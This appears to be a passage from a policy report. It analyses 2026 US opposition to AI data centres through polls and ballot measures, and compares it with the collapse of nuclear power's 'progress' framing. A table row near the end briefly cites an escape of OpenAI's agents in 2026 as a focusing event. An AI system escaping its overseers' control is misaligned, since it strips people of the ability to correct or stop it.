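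Polls show clear opposition to AI data centres, but the level depends on how the question is asked. In March 2026 Gallup found seven in ten Americans against an AI data centre in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*), while Annenberg found 49 per cent opposed in the same season. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30 per cent did. Among those who took a side, 70 per cent were opposed, matching Gallup's figure. By July that share had risen to 81 per cent.

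Opposition also depends on distance, especially among Republicans. A New York Times and Siena University poll in early September asked likely voters about building data centres in the United States "to support artificial intelligence". Of those polled, 61 per cent were opposed, but Trump's voters split 49 to 47 in favour, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). When Annenberg asked about construction in "your area", without mentioning AI, Republicans opposed it by 54 per cent to 19. Republicans may associate data centres with a policy their president champions when the question is national, but think about the effects near their homes when it is local.

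The Associated Press and NORC published a poll of 3,424 adults on 16 September, during that month's alarm about extinction, but they had finished the interviews in July. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that 53 per cent were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. About six in ten adults, and most Republicans, wanted to limit the number of new data centres.

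### What voters approved

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, as Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported. Voters favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted up to about 46 measures, and about half were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters declined to require extra public hearings for large industrial projects.

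Capital B wrote that the other places had either banned construction or halted every planned facility, but many of the measures were much milder. They included:

- caps on electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts, which was the most common approach;
- limits on a building's size or on the use of farmland and open land;
- a requirement for voters' approval of large projects;
- conditions on the tax breaks and other incentives that a town may offer;
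- pauses of a fixed length, such as 180 days, while officials write rules;
- outright bans, which The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found in at least six places.

A Kansas measure combines several of these ideas. It places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

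Opponents of data centres won nearly every ballot measure, but this overstates national opposition because measures usually reach the ballot where people have already organised. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that bans won 76 and 77 per cent of the vote in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard. But in a statewide poll that October, cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed a data centre in their community.

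### How one town's win could help the next

The feedback begins with a data centre's neighbours, who live with it every day. They have more reason to attend a council meeting than its customers, who may live anywhere and hardly notice where it stands. The neighbours form groups, and a group that wins leaves a text that others can copy. Officials elsewhere then see that restricting data centres is popular and carries little risk.

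There is good evidence that residents organised. Capital B reports that citizens' petitions, rather than elected officials, produced more than half of the November measures. Wealthy sponsors are an unlikely explanation, since most industry money went to the other side. An opposition group estimated that the industry outspent its opponents by about 100 to 1, though the group had an obvious interest in a high figure.

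The spread from town to town is harder to prove. In April 2026 Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures in four states. In June, Monterey Park became the first city in California to vote for a ban, and Baustin's *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026) reported that the ban's organisers hoped other cities would follow. By November there were 41 measures. But companies were also proposing more sites, and each proposal gave another town its own reason to act. In Janesville, Wisconsin, for example, a developer wanted to build 11 data-centre buildings for 8 billion dollars on an old car-factory site, and a petition sought to require voters' approval for costly projects there (Ballotpedia, 2026).

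The 25-megawatt cap is better evidence of copying. Many towns could independently come to dislike large data centres, but they would be unlikely to all choose the same number. National Law Review notes that critics see no clear technical basis for the figure. The towns may have borrowed from one another or from a single campaign's draft, and a researcher could document either by comparing the texts.

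Officials' behaviour fits the last step. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early advocate of data centres, introduced a bill in 2026 to make operators pay for the extra electricity and water they need. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, froze several projects pending an audit. By then more than 530 counties and municipalities had restrictions or bans, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won the governorship of Georgia after promising a pause, expected little resistance to a statewide one because many local governments had "already taken that first step" with their own restrictions.

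Abbott and Husted both moved towards the opposition but still lost in November. It's hard to say how much the issue hurt them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor, but the question combined two subjects. Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

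Abbott's freeze on permits may continue after he leaves office. In CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, the investment adviser Gordon Johnson points out that Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned for a temporary ban, can keep permits frozen without a new law. This is a small example of path dependence, because the pause will now continue unless someone decides to end it.

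Restrictions could also spread the conflict by moving projects. Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect some developers to go to other states, where new neighbours would face the same costs and could copy the restrictions. So far, the effect on construction is small. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to open by 2027. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of those would fit under a 25-megawatt cap, so a town that adopted one could still get several small data centres.

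### Does it change how people see AI?

Direct experience of local costs can't explain opposition on this scale. In a February 2026 poll of politically competitive areas (Navigator Research, *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers*), only 8 per cent of people said they lived close to a data centre, and 47 per cent did not know where any in their area were. Most opponents must have learned about the problem from news, campaigns or other people. That makes interpretive feedback possible, but it doesn't show whether they came to think worse of AI or only of data centres.

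The best test comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed 1,241 people twice. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 percentage points within this group. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. Over those four months, at least, opposition to data centres moved separately from expectations about AI's effect on the country. Demand for more regulation was high both times and did not clearly change. Only 29 per cent of heavy AI users expected harm from AI, compared with 54 per cent of non-users, but the two groups opposed local data centres almost equally, at 60 and 64 per cent.

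Navigator, by contrast, found that views of AI worsened over a longer period. In December 2025, 49 per cent of respondents viewed AI favourably and 41 per cent unfavourably. By September 2026, 42 per cent viewed it favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. Boudreau notes that AI was least popular in the Midwest, the South and rural areas, where much of the data-centre construction is happening. Data centres may have worsened opinions of AI there, though these places differ from cities in many other ways. The September survey also came out during the extinction warnings, whereas Annenberg's had finished in July.

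Distrust of AI can also lead people to oppose data centres. In the New York Times and Siena poll, 18 per cent gave distrust or dislike of AI as their main concern about data centres, compared with 32 per cent who named water or the environment. For some people, opposing a data centre is a practical way to oppose AI, because data centres are the only part of the technology that needs their town's permission.

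In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested more directly whether environmental arguments change opinions about AI. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings. Two others read that AI's electricity demand could rival that of whole countries, and that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. The fifth read nothing. One version of each message cited a scientist and the other a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

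The table shows the difference from the group that read nothing, on scales from −100 to +100. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Opinion | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5* | −29.4* |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 | +5.4* |
| Government should subsidise AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4* | −6.3* |
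| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5* |

According to the paper's summary, the positive text reduced support for regulation, but that result was not statistically significant. The fall in support for subsidies after the negative text is also not significant without adjustments for participants' backgrounds. The large rise in support for subsidies after the positive text is less surprising than it looks, because that text praised energy savings in buildings, which the subsidy would fund.

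The last row matters most for feedback because it shows that an environmental framing can spread to AI in general. After reading a short text about electricity, people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Annenberg found no such spread in ordinary life, perhaps because the experiment's text blamed AI by name, whereas people angry about a nearby data centre can blame the developer or the council. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after reading, and none of its texts mentioned a local site.

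Politicians have connected data centres to AI regulation, whether or not voters do. McGuire reports in *The Coming AI Backlash* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national halt to data-centre construction until strong AI regulations are in place. They were using a remedy for local costs as leverage for rules about AI itself.

### Who pays and who gains

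The industry's defenders dispute that data centres are to blame for rising bills. Household electricity prices rose by 27 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and household gas prices by 26 per cent, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Data centres can't explain most of the rise in gas prices unless the power stations that supply them drove it up, so other causes were probably important for both gas and electricity. Among people whose home energy costs had gone up, 64 per cent said a major reason was that utilities wanted to make more money.

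A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends 100 million dollars a year on its grid and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A new data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what a 29-megawatt facility uses running continuously. If the existing grid can carry the load, the charge falls to 8 cents because the same spending is spread over more sales. If the utility must spend another 50 million dollars a year and spreads the cost equally over all sales, the charge rises to 12 cents. Neighbours break even if the extra spending is 25 million dollars a year. They also break even at any level of spending if the data centre pays for the whole expansion. Extra demand can also raise the price of the electricity itself.

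National averages therefore neither prove nor refute a particular town's complaint about electricity. The same is true of water. Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University, calls data centres' water use "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". Pressure on electricity supplies is likely to grow. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report projects that data centres could use 11.8 per cent of American electricity by 2030.

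Data centres are still being built and the local costs continue, so the framing has not outlasted the conditions that produced it. Feedback may explain how fast the framing spread and why the restrictions resemble one another, but residents would have a reason to object even without it.

Data centres also create beneficiaries, who should organise to defend them if the theory of material feedback is right. Supporters promise growth and tax revenue for struggling regions, and unions have generally been more supportive than the public because the construction work pays well. But many of those workers leave when the building is finished, and tax breaks can reduce what a town or state collects. Bottoms plans to review Georgia's tax breaks. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, only about two in ten people thought data centres were very or extremely beneficial for jobs, and about a third saw little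 or no benefit.

The restrictions may create a more durable group of beneficiaries. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and according to National Law Review, owners of existing data centres are likely to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Companies that opposed the caps could then profit if the caps remain.

If people mainly object to their bills, companies could address that by paying more. Navigator tested this idea in December 2025 by comparing two replies with an argument for building more data centres to create jobs and keep up with China. Voters preferred the reply demanding consumer protection and a fair share from technology companies to that argument by 44 points, but they preferred the reply calling for construction to be slowed or stopped by only 4 points. By September, most wanted a slowdown or a halt.

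Trump has since obtained a "ratepayer protection pledge", in which technology companies, governors and utilities promise that data centres will pay their own way. That might help, because support for a local data centre fell from 37 to 23 per cent in an early 2026 Politico poll if it would add 5 dollars to monthly bills, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people's opinions depended more on how they expected a data centre to affect life in their community, which a lower bill would not change.

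## How a settled framing was overturned: nuclear power and the evidence on reframing

Civilian nuclear power in the United States is a rare completed case of a framing that lasted for decades and then collapsed. In the early 1960s, local opponents stopped proposed plants at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City, but most of the country still associated nuclear power with progress. Twenty years later, the industry was in decline and the institutions that had protected it were gone.

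### The peaceful atom

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. According to *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), Americans were convinced a year later that it would make electricity "too cheap to meter". A friendly congressional committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated the industry. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) calls the alliance of utilities, agency and committee the "uranium triangle" because each gained something from the other two.

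The alliance also limited what people argued about, which is menu contraction at an early stage. According to the Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, the debate in the 1950s was over how government should encourage commercial nuclear power, and whether it should do so was hardly an issue.

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists Gamson and Modigliani traced coverage from 1945 onwards in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. They sorted it into "packages", each with a central idea and its own images and catchphrases. The progress package, which had almost no competition for about two decades, presented the reactor as the latest in a line of great inventions and its critics as timid. Its proponents often asked whether people would still be using kerosene lamps if the electric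 chair had come before the electric light. The package also treated nuclear power as separate from nuclear weapons, so that fear of the weapons did not spread to the reactors.

Two reactor accidents during those years did not become national scandals. In July 1959, 13 of the 43 fuel elements in an experimental reactor near Los Angeles partially melted. In 1966, fuel melted at Fermi 1, near Detroit, and repairs took four years. According to Gamson and Modigliani, journalists in 1966 had no rival package that would let them readily treat an accident as a sign of a larger problem. The best-known book on the Detroit accident, John Fuller's *We Almost Lost Detroit*, came out nine years later. However, an accident that forced no evacuation would have been a modest story under any framing, so the limited attention is only weak evidence that the progress package kept these accidents out of the news.

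### Rivals before Three Mile Island

By the end of the 1960s, opponents had better arguments. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that citizen groups could not find respectable technical support for their fear that a plant might blow up, and turned instead to the small amounts of radiation that reactors release in normal use. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at one of the AEC's own laboratories, had been warning about cancer and genetic damage from these releases since 1969, and in 1971 the AEC made concessions.

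Other critics attacked the people in charge. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* described a "self-serving network of cooperation" among the AEC, its congressional committee, the utilities, fuel suppliers and banks. Gamson and Modigliani call this package public accountability. Other packages included "runaway", in which people have lost control of the technology, "soft paths", which favoured smaller and gentler sources of energy, and one that presented reactors as a bad investment. Supporters also changed their argument after the 1973 oil embargo, presenting nuclear power as a route to energy independence.

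Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems that draw on each other, and they did not claim that coverage had caused the change in opinion. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that partly adopts their method, finds four successive packages in 34 years of anti-nuclear rhetoric and concludes that such rhetoric "requires maintenance", meaning that somebody had to keep making the case.

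### New regulators, courts and states

Baumgartner and Jones attribute the collapse to the image of nuclear power changing together with its venue, the institution with authority over it. A worse image gives judges and politicians who were not originally involved a reason to take an interest. They hold hearings where critics can speak, journalists report the criticism, and the image gets worse still.

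Baumgartner and Jones studied this process across eight issues, including pesticides, smoking and nuclear power, by coding decades of magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records, regulatory data, share prices and lists of interest groups. They found that every policy has several competing images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. Their comparison of trends over long periods is good evidence that image and venue changed together, but it can't fully establish which changed the other.

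A court case shows the change of venue most clearly. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had not complied with a new environmental law, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed. The AEC now had to write its own environmental impact statements covering more than radiation, and licensing stopped for 18 months.

According to Benson's figures, reactors that received a construction permit before the ruling had waited 14 months on average. Those under review at the time of the ruling waited 40 months, and those whose owners applied afterwards waited 33. The average wait for an operating licence rose from 21 months before the ruling to 46 months for reactors under review at the time.

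The regulator changed as well. In August 1971 President Nixon put the AEC under James Schlesinger, an economist, who told the industry that October not to expect the agency to fight its battles. Hearings on emergency cooling systems began the next year and ran for 18 months. Three states and an alliance of sixty campaign groups took part, and critics accused the AEC of suppressing doubts among its own engineers. The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation, and Congress replaced it with a separate safety regulator, which began work in 1975. The friendly committee ceased to exist in 1977, after several of its long-serving members had retired or lost their seats.

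From the 1970s, state governments also intervened in federal licensing cases, and liberal states were more likely than others to do so. A typical increase in a state's participation was associated with a 9 per cent longer wait for an operating licence. The sociologist Christian Joppke, whom Benson quotes, saw the shift as mutually reinforcing because campaigners gained access to officials and friendly legislators gained popularity by helping them.

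Benson warns that the data can't establish cause. Review times had begun to rise in the late 1960s, before the ruling. Opponents also had less success at the hearings than the delays suggest. An earlier study by Cohen, which Benson reviews, found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet permits took about 11 months longer when someone raised the prevention or containment of accidents. Cohen attributed the delays mainly to the regulators' own uncertainty about safety. If Cohen is right, the new venues mattered largely because they made officials deal with doubts that engineers already had.

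The scrutiny may have improved safety. Reactors that spent 10 per cent longer under review for an operating licence later reported about 4 per cent fewer minor safety incidents, after allowing for age, design and other conditions. This suggests the critics' framing had some substance, though the careful reviews may have coincided with other improvements that reduced incidents.

The main rival explanation is economic. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident at that plant. In the 1980s, high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand and construction costs far above budget led utilities to abandon more. These causes are hard to separate from the change of framing, because a longer review also increases the interest owed on a half-built plant. But utilities would probably have cancelled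 many reactors even if public opinion had stayed favourable.

### An accident with an explanation ready

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By then journalists had several ways to interpret a nuclear accident. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the main interpretations of this one were public accountability and runaway technology, and *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Journalists then looked for bad management and construction flaws at other plants.

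The public reacted sharply but briefly. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than forty polls. The table shows answers to one question that the pollster Harris asked repeatedly about whether to build more nuclear plants.

| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
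| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

By August, supporters had regained 18 of the 25 points they had lost. Their lead shrank again in late October, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident and brought the subject back into the news. The Harris figures fit the view of the risk researcher Alan Mazur, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting.

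Much of the change had come before the accident. In October 1978 Harris found a majority of 56 to 35 per cent against a nuclear plant in the respondent's own community, a reversal from previous years, and the accident barely altered that figure. It also had little effect on beliefs about safety. In October 1978, 64 per cent called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, and 67 per cent did in the week after the accident.

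Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the Three Mile Island accident according to what they already thought. Supporters could take comfort because nobody had been hurt and the emergency systems had worked, while opponents believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42 per cent felt less inclined to support nuclear power and an equal share reported no effect. Only 23 per cent wanted to close every plant. Three Mile Island gave critics a symbol, but it cannot have overturned the progress framing, since courts, regulators and local opinion had shifted before the accident.

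### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A utility needed one federal permit to build a reactor and another to run it, so opponents always knew where to object. No American law requires a licence to train an AI model. Data centres do need permission to be built, which may be why the fight over them resembles the nuclear one more than other fights over AI do.

AI has also never had a framing as unchallenged as nuclear power's was in the 1950s. The race framing comes closest, but only in Washington, and no single agency or committee's loss of authority would end it. Critics have published objections to it since 2018, so there are many rival framings, but no institution is required to consider them.

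The economics differ too. Utilities gave up on reactors partly because they expected to sell less electricity, whereas demand for AI is growing. A town that blocked a reactor could burn coal instead, but a government that blocks an AI model may find its citizens using a foreign one, and the race framing relies on this point. People also use AI themselves, so they can compare warnings with their own experience, which nobody could do with a reactor.

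### How long does a framing effect last?

Polls taken after an accident reflect both the event and the way people describe it, while experiments can separate the two. The experiments also raise the question of how any framing could last for twenty years if framings change opinions for only days or weeks.

The American political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran the best-known experiments on competing framings. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), adults and students gave their views on limiting urban growth or on a rally by an extremist group. Some had first read arguments from one side only and others from both, and the number and strength of the arguments varied. An argument's strength affected people's views more than how often they saw it. Reading both sides changed the effects of framing but did not remove them.

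In real debates, people hear the two sides at different times, so in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave too much weight to the latest message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message as they received it tended to keep the opinion they had formed from it.

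In *Getting Real* (2011), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese measured how framing effects fade. They showed 625 people a news framing and tested for its effect immediately and after one day, one week and two weeks. The effect was surprisingly persistent, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics, who probably knew enough to make sense of the story but not enough to have settled views.

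Other studies of how long messages affect opinion have had mixed results. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in 2003 that a framing effect disappeared within ten days. Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces still had a measurable, though smaller, effect a month after people read them. In a field experiment published in 2011, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised television advertising in a Texas campaign for governor and found strong effects that soon wore off. Opinion pieces give readers more reasons than a 30-second advertisement can, which may partly explain why their effects lasted longer. None of these studies followed people for more than a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about a framing that lasted from 1955 to 1970.

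### What does the lasting

The usual reply is that institutions and repetition make a framing last, and that individual memory doesn't have to. The arithmetic of repetition is simple. Suppose one message shifts a person's opinion by s points, and a share r of that shift survives until the next message a week later. After many weeks, the total effect just after each message is

s + rs + r²s + … = s/(1 − r)

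Suppose people receive one message a week, each message initially shifts opinion by s = 4 points, and half of the effect survives each week. The combined effect eventually levels off at 8 points just after each message and 4 points just before the next. If the messages stop, only half a point remains four weeks after the last one. Regular repetition can therefore sustain a framing's effect on opinion for decades, even though the effect of each message almost disappears within a month.

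If the effect comes from repetition, as this reply holds, then the real explanation may be whoever pays for the repetition. That rival account has come up in nearly every AI case. Chong and Druckman's results also limit what repetition can do. Repeating a weak argument achieves little because its s is close to zero, and an equally strong opponent who speaks as often would cancel most of the remaining effect.

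Institutions better explain how a framing can last, because they can work without persuading anyone. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling, every applicant for a reactor licence had to undergo an environmental review, including applicants who thought it a waste of time. The AEC in its early years had the opposite effect, leaving critics almost nowhere to speak. The short life of framing effects is therefore a serious objection to any claim that the public has permanently absorbed a framing of AI, but a much weaker objection to a claim about a statute, an agency or a licensing rule.

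### Routes to revision

The nuclear case suggests five ways an established framing can be overturned. Their counterparts for AI are less exact, and most are too recent to judge.

| Route | Nuclear power | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A focusing event with an alternative ready | Three Mile Island, after ten years of rival packages | The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026, after years of warnings about control |
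| A new constituency | Neighbours, environmentalists, consumer advocates | Neighbours of data centres |
| A new venue | Federal courts and state governments | Local ballots; the suit filed in San Francisco |
| A changed legal category | Environmental law made a reactor more than a radiation hazard | The AI Act's added category for models with systemic risk |
| Scheduled review | A second licence before a finished reactor could run | An expiry date or fixed review for a law or agency |

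The routes by which the nuclear framing was overturned worked in combination. At Calvert Cliffs, a local group used a new law to get a new kind of court hearing, and licensing would not have stopped without all three. An event alone had less effect, and much of the shock of Three Mile Island soon wore off. A new label has even less effect when nothing else changes, as when Britain's AI institute kept most of its work after ministers renamed it.

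Scheduled review is the only one of the five that does not depend on a disaster or a movement. The two reactors at Calvert Cliffs were waiting for their operating licences when opponents sued, and this second licensing stage gave critics an opening that a single permit would have closed. Reconsidering at that point was expensive because the company had already built most of the plant, and the reactors eventually got their licences. An industry can use a review date to weaken a rule just as campaigners can use it to strengthen one, but both have to argue the case again in public.

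### A framing for two kinds of voter

A new base of support is easier to build when people with opposed politics can accept the same framing. Stone, who had earlier compared the metaphors used in legislatures, looked for such a framing in Britain in the 2026 report *UK Compass*. For the report, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, with extra interviews among ethnic minorities and in closely fought constituencies. After weighting, the sample was equivalent to 2,774 adults.

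Only one of the framings Stone tested appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. It presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. The framing fit what most respondents already believed, since 68 per cent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and only 10 per cent thought it would benefit the working or middle class.

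Stone also had people rate five policy messages from 0 to 100 as they listened. The messages that did best named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages with no plan did well at first, but lost their appeal on reflection and divided people by party. Experiments that end when the message ends can miss this later change. The public rarely used the metaphors politicians like. The most common of these, AI as a journey, made up 2.3 per cent of the language people used about AI.

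The billionaire framing passed a real but fairly easy test. It matched a belief most respondents already held, so it may have drawn on their opinions without changing any. Respondents compared it with one alternative, and no opponent rebutted it. Nobody checked a month later whether the preference had lasted.

People who agree on the culprit may still disagree about the remedy. In the whole sample, 85 per cent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, yet 80 per cent did not trust the government to control it. Stone finds that former Labour voters who are anxious about AI tend to move to the Greens if they still trust the state to act and to Reform if they don't. The two groups could form a coalition against technology billionaires and then split over who should regulate them.

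### When the new framing settles

The framing that replaced the view of nuclear power as progress also became hard to change. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition* argues that attitudes realigned along cultural lines in the 1970s and that little has happened since to move them. The institute supports nuclear power and has an interest in describing opposition as a holdover from that period. The paper also gives little attention to new evidence such as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which gave people a new reason for fear whatever their earlier views.

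Still, most critics in the 1970s were not comparing the dangers of reactors with those of climate change. By the time that comparison became pressing, regulations, reporting habits and public associations had already formed around an earlier argument. The framing changed slowly, and Big Think dates a partial turn in favour of nuclear power to 2001, under President George W. Bush. Brookings' *The Real Risk of Nuclear Power* (2009) noted broader public support than in earlier decades, along with hopes of energy independence and low-carbon electricity. Ainsworth (2026) describes how people once associated nuclear power with catastrophe but now increasingly present it as necessary for cutting emissions.

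The same could happen with AI. A law written around extinction, Chinese competition or electricity bills would leave behind staff, forms and definitions suited to that danger, and officials would probably use them when a different danger appeared. Critics who have just overturned an old framing are unlikely to ask for a review date, because the review could undo their own success.
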